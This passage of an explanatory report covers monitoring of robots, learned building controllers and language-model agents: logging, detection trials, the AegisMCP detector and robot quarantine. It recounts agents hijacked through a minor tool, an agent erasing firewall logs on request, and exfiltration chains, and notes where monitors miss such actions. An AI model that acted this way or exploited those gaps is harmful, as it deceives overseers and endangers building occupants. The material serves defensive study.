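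*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes fallbacks that engineers would test beforehand in drills and simulations. In buildings, the fallback would keep temperature and air quality within bounds and stop aggressive energy saving while protected groups are present. In a power shortage, it would rotate power cuts but exempt clinics and lifts. For the conference centre, the same approach would mean deciding in advance which 15 rooms can wait.

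### What EU law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including connected devices and software. Manufacturers have had to meet its reporting duties since 11 September 2026. Its design requirements apply from 11 December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Products already on the market by then have to meet the design requirements only if somebody substantially modifies them later, so many of the robots and thermostats now in buildings will be exempt from those requirements.

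The Act requires manufacturers to control access and protect commands from unauthorised changes where their risk assessment makes this relevant. It also requires them, in the wording of *Annex 1.1(3)(g)* on myctrl.tools, to minimise a product's "own negative impact on the availability of services provided by other devices or networks". The site's numbering differs from the adopted Act's, so a manufacturer should take the exact wording from the official text. Under the site's wording, the duty would cover a robot whose repeated connection attempts overload a lift's server. It probably would not cover a cooling controller that makes fans on other floors work harder, because the fans remain available.

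The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires that losing or regaining a network connection not create a hazard (Council of the EU, 2023). For example, a machine must not start unexpectedly, and a lost connection must not prevent it from stopping. Where machines are designed to work together, their stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment if letting it run would be dangerous. The Helsinki robot had the opposite problem, since its emergency stop cancelled the signal that held the lift doors open. An engineer therefore has to decide for each connected device whether stopping or continuing is safer.

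Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, notes that the Regulation also covers robot autonomy and systems with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a system must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. Cristal Standards (2025) notes that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour". The term seems to cover a controller that retrains every day, like the one in Luo and colleagues' cooling plants. It is less clear whether it covers a robot whose maker trained its software once and then froze it.

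## Monitoring a machine's effect on other devices

A delivery robot can finish every trip on time while the queue for the lifts grows, and a cooling controller can meet its energy target while fans on other floors work harder. The machine's own records look normal in both cases, because the effect appears in the lift's waiting times or on the fans' electricity meter. Cynerio, for example, discovered the TUG flaws after noticing odd traffic that seemed to come from lift and door sensors. Monitoring has to catch effects that nobody anticipated when setting permissions and limits to stop harmful commands.

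### An on/off trial

The simplest way to measure influence is to compare the affected device with and without the other machine:

measured influence = average with the machine − average without it

In an illustrative trial, a hospital sets aside 28 days and draws lots to choose the 14 on which its delivery robots run. People wait 38 seconds for a lift on average on the days with robots and 30 seconds on the days without, so the measured influence is 8 seconds. The daily averages vary too, with a standard deviation of 6 seconds in each group. The uncertainty in the difference is therefore

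standard error = 6 × √(1/14 + 1/14) ≈ 2.3 seconds

The 8-second gap is about 3.5 standard errors. If the robots made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance in fewer than two trials in 1,000. The 95% range for the true effect is about 3 to 13 seconds.

Drawing lots prevents the choice of days from biasing the result. If managers chose, they might run the robots on weekdays and turn them off at weekends, and the 8 seconds would include the effect of weekday visitors. Most of the busy days can still fall in one group by chance, but the standard error allows for that. The hospital can reduce this risk by drawing lots separately for each day of the week, so that the robots run on two of the four Mondays.

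Randomly choosing which days the robots run leaves other problems. On days without robots, porters carry the same goods and use the same lifts, so the trial compares robots with porters rather than with no deliveries. Staff who see robots in the corridor may take the stairs, which shortens the lift queue and hides part of the effect. Deliveries left over from one day can add traffic to the next. The result applies only to the season and number of robots tested, and it does not show which part of the robots' behaviour causes the delay.

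An average delay doesn't show how the delay is distributed among passengers. If all of it fell on the quarter who travel at shift changes, each of them would wait 32 seconds longer and everyone else's wait would be unchanged.

Analysts can also make the evidence look stronger than it is by counting rides instead of days. Suppose the lifts serve 300 rides a day and individual waits have a standard deviation of 40 seconds. Treating all 8,400 rides as independent would make the difference about nine standard errors. But rides on the same day are not independent, because they share the same visitors, weather and staffing, and the hospital randomized only 28 days.

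Smaller effects need longer trials. To detect a 2-second delay as clearly as this 8-second one, the hospital would need 16 times as many days, or 224 with robots and 224 without. A trial of a cooling controller would work the same way, with meters on both the fans and the plant. This method does not suit rare events, such as a door that unlocks once a month at night, so investigators have to trace them individually.

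### What a log must contain

Suppose the fans on the third floor of an office speed up at 14:12 because a learned controller raised the temperature of the chilled water. To trace the change in fan speed back to the controller, an engineer needs six things from the logs.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The learned controller, under its own account |
| Authority | Permission to set chilled water between 6 and 9 °C until 18:00 |
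| State seen | Outdoor air at 24 °C and chilled water at 6 °C, read at 13:59 |
| Command | Set the chilled water to 8 °C, sent at 14:00 |
| Result | Chiller accepted the command at 14:00; water reached 8 °C at 14:09 |
| Common clock | All devices take their time from one source |

Without a common clock, devices' logs can show events in the wrong order. If the fan controller's clock ran five minutes slow, its log would put the speed increase at 14:07, two minutes before the water reached 8 °C. The engineer might then rule out the chilled water as the cause.

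A record of the state the controller saw helps to distinguish a bad decision from bad information. If a faulty sensor reported 14 °C outdoors, the controller may have chosen sensibly from a false reading, and the sensor needs the repair. The recorded result should come from a measurement, because a device can accept a command and not act on it, as in the BACnet lighting test. In the design that Zhou recommends for home servers, the programs that operate the devices also write the results into the audit record.

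*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with partners from six other countries, recommends giving an AI system a logged identity distinct from those of ordinary machines and users. Operational technology means the systems that run physical equipment. If a learned controller sent commands through an engineer's account, the log would attribute them to the engineer.

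Giving each machine its own identity is not enough when somebody misuses the machine. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that an attacker controls through a minor tool. The agent changes contracts and approves payments under its own trusted identity, so the records look legitimate. The fleet server that opened the pharmacy for a cleaning robot would leave equally normal records. The log therefore has to include the original request as well as the last machine to pass it on.

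In another of the guidance's scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. A separate record-keeper like HearthNet's reduces this risk.

Many building devices keep few records or none. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which covers building automation, lists limited logging among the main constraints on securing these systems. It recommends monitoring the points where the equipment network meets other networks. Records from those points can show that a command reached a chiller even if the chiller stores nothing, but they miss anything that travels through the air.

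### Effects that leave no message

When a robot sets off a motion sensor, no command connects the two, so investigators have to infer the cause from timing.

Suppose a ward door unlocks 40 times during an eight-hour night, and a delivery robot passes its motion sensor 30 times, staying in range for 20 seconds each time. The robot is in range for ten minutes, or about 2% of the night. If people caused all the unlockings, at times unrelated to the robot's passes, on average fewer than one would happen while it was in range. If 15 do, the robot probably caused most of them, although the count is not enough to tell which ones.

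The inference fails if robots and people tend to move at the same time. Nurses may come to the door because the robot has arrived, or a shift change may bring both. The hospital could test this by sending the robot down another corridor on randomly chosen nights and counting how often the door unlocks.

Heat is harder to trace because it acts slowly. If a room takes 40 minutes to reach the temperature that opens its window, the cause could be a charging robot, the afternoon sun, a full meeting or a change in the chilled water. Several of these may have contributed, and removing any one might have kept the window shut. In that case, it is more useful to log how much each source added than to look for a single cause. Engineers can find this by switching sources off one at a time or measuring them separately, as Ozmen and colleagues did in their test house.

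### Detecting trouble as it happens

An on/off trial takes weeks, whereas a live detector has to judge events within seconds or minutes. CISA describes two approaches to detecting abnormal behaviour in equipment networks. Baseline detection learns what is normal and flags departures from it, such as a lift stopping on the fourth floor twice as often as on other Tuesdays. Specification-based detection checks behaviour against written limits, such as "the doors never stay open for more than 90 seconds".

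A baseline has to cover every way the building normally operates. With a baseline built only from summer data, the first cold morning of autumn would look like a fault. A written range avoids this problem but cannot cover failures nobody thought of. CISA also suggests watching how often each machine sends messages, because a false sender may add extra messages whose contents look valid.

Other detectors track the robot's movement. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2017) uses the physics of a small robot's motion to detect attacks on its motors and sensors. Across 20 experiments, the rates of false alarms and missed attacks both averaged below 1%, and detection took no more than 0.4 seconds on average. The method in *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) needs no examples of attacks. A neural network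 learns how robots in a group normally move as they spread out over an area, and a separate test classifies each robot as normal or antagonistic.

A robot may report false data about its own movements. An attacker can replay old readings while the robot does something else, so *ViSTR-GP* (2025) argues for checking industrial robots against independent physical evidence. Energy use can provide this evidence because it can be measured outside the production network. In a hospital, a camera or the lift's door sensor could serve the same purpose.

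Even a perfect movement detector would miss the lift delay in the illustrative trial, because every robot there drove normally. The hospital would need a separate alarm on the lift's waiting times.

### The multi-robot segmentation experiment

In *Implementation of Dynamic Microsegmentation for a Multi-Robot Network*, Raval, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what could happen after a detector raises an alarm. Their laboratory network at Texas A&M University had a central controller and three small TurtleBot robots, each with a Raspberry Pi. A commercial device from the security company ColorTokens enforced rules about which machines could communicate.

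Each machine had a role tag and an infection tag, the latter set to "yes" or "no". Robots marked "no" were in a group that could exchange data with one another and receive commands, while those marked "yes" went into a quarantine group whose rules blocked all traffic to and from them.

The researchers themselves tagged the robots as infected, instead of using a detector, so that they could test the isolation alone. The experiment therefore did not measure how often the system would miss an attack or tag a healthy robot as infected. The researchers propose that a detector could set the tag using network traffic, data from the robot's own computer and the robot's physical position, and they have built such detectors in earlier work.

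A script on the controller then carried out the isolation:

1. It fetched a list of the machines on the network and their tags.
2. When a robot's infection tag changed to "yes", it sent the change to ColorTokens' cloud platform.
3. The platform moved the robot into the quarantine group and sent new rules to the device on the local network, without asking a person for approval.
4. When the tag changed back to "no", the robot returned to its normal group.

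The script repeated this every five minutes, the platform's default interval, which users can shorten. Raval and colleagues report that isolation took effect within one cycle but give no time in seconds. If an alarm is equally likely at any point in the cycle, the wait for the next check alone would average two and a half minutes. In that time, a hospital cart travelling at 0.76 metres a second, the speed Smith used in his lift study, would cover 114 metres.

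The blocking stopped the controller from reaching an isolated robot. All 17 test packets failed, and so did an attempt to log in remotely. Raval and colleagues do not report a similar test of messages sent by the robot, which would matter more if it were attacking its neighbours. In the run they present, all three robots were tagged as infected, so it does not show whether healthy robots could keep working while others were isolated. Communication returned without a restart after they cleared the tags.

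The script read the infection tags from a file on the controller. Anyone who could edit the file could release an infected robot or quarantine the whole fleet, so the file would need protection as strong as the firewall's. ColorTokens supplied the platform and helped fund the work.

### How AegisMCP scores a chain of actions

In *AegisMCP*, Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025) built a detector for homes where language-model agents control devices through the Model Context Protocol. It looks for harmful combinations of permitted actions. For example, an agent might leak data by reading a configuration file, summarising it, writing a harmless log entry and sending the summary to an unfamiliar internet address.

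AegisMCP represents these actions as a graph. The points are agents, the servers that offer tools, the tools, devices, and internet addresses. A line joins two points when an agent uses a tool, installs a new server, operates a device or sends data outside the home. Every ten seconds, the detector builds a graph of the latest events and gives each new line a score based on:

- how unusual the connection looks to a neural network trained on normal activity;
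- the shape of the whole job, such as its length and whether it began with an installation;
- whether that kind of connection has occurred recently;
- details such as the amount of data and its destination.

A weighted sum of these scores determines whether the detector ignores the event, marks it for observation or raises a serious alert. Some patterns, such as a door unlocking at night, can raise the severity directly.

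The test home ran on a small computer with 19 simulated devices and a real camera with a siren. The test used one to two days of generated activity, divided into sessions, each a connected series of agent actions. About 10% of the sessions were attacks. With the alarm threshold set to flag at most 2% of harmless sessions, AegisMCP caught 55.7% of attack sessions. A detector that used only network traffic caught 12.7%, and one that used the order of actions without the graph caught 22.8%.

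The attacks in this comparison stole data or installed a malicious server. The researchers also staged physical attacks, such as silencing the siren, but do not give a detection rate for them. They labelled attacks using written rules, with spot checks. The rules included some of the patterns that AegisMCP scores, such as a new server followed by use of its tools, so the 55.7% may partly measure how well the detector reproduces the rules.

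The neural network takes less than a millisecond, but the system works in ten-second batches, so it is too slow to prevent a fast action such as a door unlocking and opening. The graph also leaves out anything that bypasses the protocol, such as a robot vacuum setting off a motion sensor by driving past. Zhan and colleagues suggest adding the devices' own event records, which would at least show that the door had opened.

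### Most alarms can be false

A detector with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. In 1,000 sessions like those in the AegisMCP test, 100 would be attacks, and the detector would catch about 56. If it flagged 2% of the 900 harmless sessions, it would raise 18 false alarms, so about three in four alarms would be real.

In an ordinary home, perhaps one session in 10,000 would be an attack. Of a million sessions, 100 would be attacks, and the detector would again catch about 56 of them. It would also raise false alarms on 2% of the harmless sessions, or nearly 20,000, so only about one alarm in 360 would be real.

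Zhan and colleagues also report a more encouraging figure of 0.072 false alarms an hour, or fewer than two a day. This is hard to reconcile with the detector's permitted false-alarm rate of 2%. If the test contained 20,000 sessions over 48 hours, flagging 2% of the harmless ones would give about 7.5 false alarms an hour. Either the detector stayed far below its permitted rate or the two figures measure different things.

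CISA advises operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, and warns that mistaken alarms distract staff and can cause unnecessary shutdowns. Operators can reduce both problems by requiring two independent signs before a disruptive response, such as an unusual door request and a robot position that does not match the job. This rule will miss attacks that produce only one sign, so the system should still record single signs for someone to review.

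### From a warning to a stop

| Response | Suitable case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warn staff and let the machine continue | Lift waits have grown over several weeks | The effect continues until somebody acts |
| Reduce its permissions | A robot keeps asking for doors outside its job | Some deliveries fail |
| Isolate it from the network | Evidence suggests that an outsider controls it | Staff may lose remote control too |
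| Stop its movement | It is about to hit somebody | It may block a door, lift or corridor |

The response should match the strength of the evidence and the harm from being wrong. Weak evidence could justify refusing a robot new access to the pharmacy while it finishes its current trip. Stopping a learned cooling controller means returning the plant to its ordinary rules, and CISA recommends setting thresholds for this switch in advance. The building's operators also have to clear the controller's old commands from the equipment, or the plant may keep following them.

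Sometimes it is better to change the affected device than the machine affecting it, as Ozmen and colleagues did when they changed the motion rules in their test house. Cutting a robot's network connection would not stop it from passing a motion sensor.

People disagree more about who may order an isolation than about warnings. Raval and colleagues' system isolates a robot without human approval. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles* instead advises operators to decide beforehand when to disconnect equipment and who may do it. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the Australian-led guidance keeps human approval for high-impact actions. For a hospital robot at night, automatically reducing its permissions and then calling the person on duty seems a reasonable compromise.

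### Why isolation can create a hazard

Suppose an alarm isolates a robot while it is riding in a lift like the one in Helsinki. The lift keeps moving because the fleet server commands it. When the doors open at the destination, the server cannot command the robot to drive out and never receives a report that it has left, so the server keeps the doors open and the landing buttons switched off. If that is the only lift, a patient in a wheelchair on another floor cannot get down.

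If a robot stops in a fire doorway when it is isolated from the network, it can keep the door from closing to contain smoke, even though the isolation worked as designed. CISA warns that isolating operational equipment can disrupt critical processes and lead to safety incidents. It suggests that "soft segmentation", a carefully defined boundary within the network, may sometimes be a better first step.

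For a robot, a safe stop needs several preparations:

- **A place to stop.** The robot should clear lifts, fire doors and escape routes first, unless moving is more dangerous than stopping.
- **A narrow connection.** The network can block everything except position reports and authenticated commands to stop or move to a safe place.
- **A way to release equipment.** The lift and doors need their own time limits, so that they return to normal if the robot or server falls silent.
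- **An independent check.** A door contact or a sensor in the lift car can confirm that the robot is clear.
- **A manual method.** Staff need a stop button and a way to release the brakes and push the robot out, because hijacked software may ignore commands.

These preparations can conflict. Releasing the lift doors on a timer is dangerous if the robot is halfway through them, so the doors also need an obstacle sensor that works without the network. Hospitals should test the procedure with a robot in each awkward place, because a test in an empty laboratory, like the one with the TurtleBots, cannot reveal a blocked lift.

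### Residents' and workers' privacy

Records of how a machine affects other devices can also reveal what people do. A door log shows when a nurse took a break, and motion readings in a flat show when the resident sleeps. Hospital staff press a button to confirm a robot's delivery and release the robot, but the times of those presses could be used to measure how quickly each ward responds.

The amount of personal data a building needs depends on what it is trying to find out. To publish the illustrative lift trial, the hospital needs only 28 daily averages, which it can calculate from call and arrival times without identifying passengers. Investigating a suspicious unlocking requires detailed records, but the building may need to keep them for only a few weeks. It could delete these records after a fixed period, keep the averages, and bar managers from using the security log to assess staff.

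AegisMCP does not store the contents of messages by default, but it keeps the time, tool and destination of each action, which could reveal when somebody opens the front door or talks to a voice assistant. CISA notes that ordinary equipment readings can reveal patterns of activity, and that a model trained on them may retain that information longer than the original system would. Zhou points out that local systems are not inherently safer, so keeping the data inside the building does not solve this. The operator still has to decide who can read the logs and for how long.

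### What the official guidance asks for

CISA and its partners tell operators to list every AI component and everything that depends on it, record inputs and outputs, and define safe behaviour. A hospital would therefore list the air-handling fans alongside the learned controller that sets their chilled water. The agencies also recommend testing AI systems away from live equipment first, and they consider language models almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions.

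The guidance's main monitoring example is a system that reads equipment data and recommends maintenance but cannot change anything. Controllers that act directly need more caution, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. The guidance advises limiting how much these controllers do without a person involved, but a controller like the one Luo and colleagues tested makes 288 decisions a day, too many for anyone to review properly. However, the guidance allows people to intervene at set thresholds, so an engineer could approve only unusual changes and let the controller handle the rest.

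CISA prefers systems that send data out of the equipment network without allowing permanent access back in. A system that only gives maintenance advice can work this way, but the advice is harder to follow for a cooling controller on a supplier's cloud server, which has to send set points back every few minutes. The building would need a gateway that accepts only those set points, within fixed ranges, and logs each one.

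All of this guidance is voluntary. The Australian-led document goes furthest, recommending AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but it mainly covers office and business software. Setting a meeting room's temperature might count as low-risk under that advice, but controlling a hospital door probably would not.
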